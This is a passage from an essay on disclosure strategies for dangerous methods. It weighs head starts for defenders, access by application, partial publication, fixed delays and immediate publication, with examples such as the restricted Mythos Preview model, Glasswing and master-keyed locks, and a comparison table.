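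Carlini and colleagues expect language models, like fuzzers, to help defenders more in the end. They still supported restricting Mythos Preview, because attackers might gain more in the short term. Fuzzers are therefore a good argument that open tools can improve security over many years, but a weaker one for releasing a powerful tool before defenders are ready. Much depends on whether a few months of preparation would change the outcome. Glasswing's partners could use those months to fix their own code, but the owners of master-keyed locks needed years and had no reason to start until somebody told them about the weakness.

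Immediate publication can also make sense for a method with no defence against it, if outsiders are about to find it anyway. Publishing then adds little harm, and nobody has to apply for access. It requires no committee or list of members, so one researcher can decide to do it alone. If others would have taken longer to find the method than that researcher expected, nobody can undo the publication.

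### Choosing between them

Several of these arrangements can follow one another. The protein team began with private repairs, then released an incomplete version of its paper, and finally offered the rest by application. Glasswing started as a head start and became access by application within six months. The table shows when each arrangement is sensible.

| Arrangement | What ends the restriction | Speed of rediscovery | Possibility of defence |
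|---|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders | Similar models spread, or the company has better safeguards | Slow enough for defenders to finish first | Possible, mainly through organisations the company can reach |
| Access by application | A committee decides that the risk has fallen | Slow | Incomplete, and researchers need the details to improve it |
| Partial publication | The authors release the rest, or others work it out | Slow for the missing part | Possible without the missing part |
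| Fixed delay | The date arrives | Slower than the delay | Possible within the delay |
| Immediate publication | There is no restriction | Fast | Possible if many people work on it; if impossible, publishing adds little harm |

A head start for defenders, a fixed delay and access by application all work poorly for a dangerous method that others are unlikely to find soon and that nobody can defend against. A head start doesn't help defenders who have no defence to prepare, and a fixed delay only postpones the harm. Access by application would let some researchers use the method and look for a defence, but each person the reviewing committee approves makes a leak more likely, and the committee might have to keep the secret for decades.
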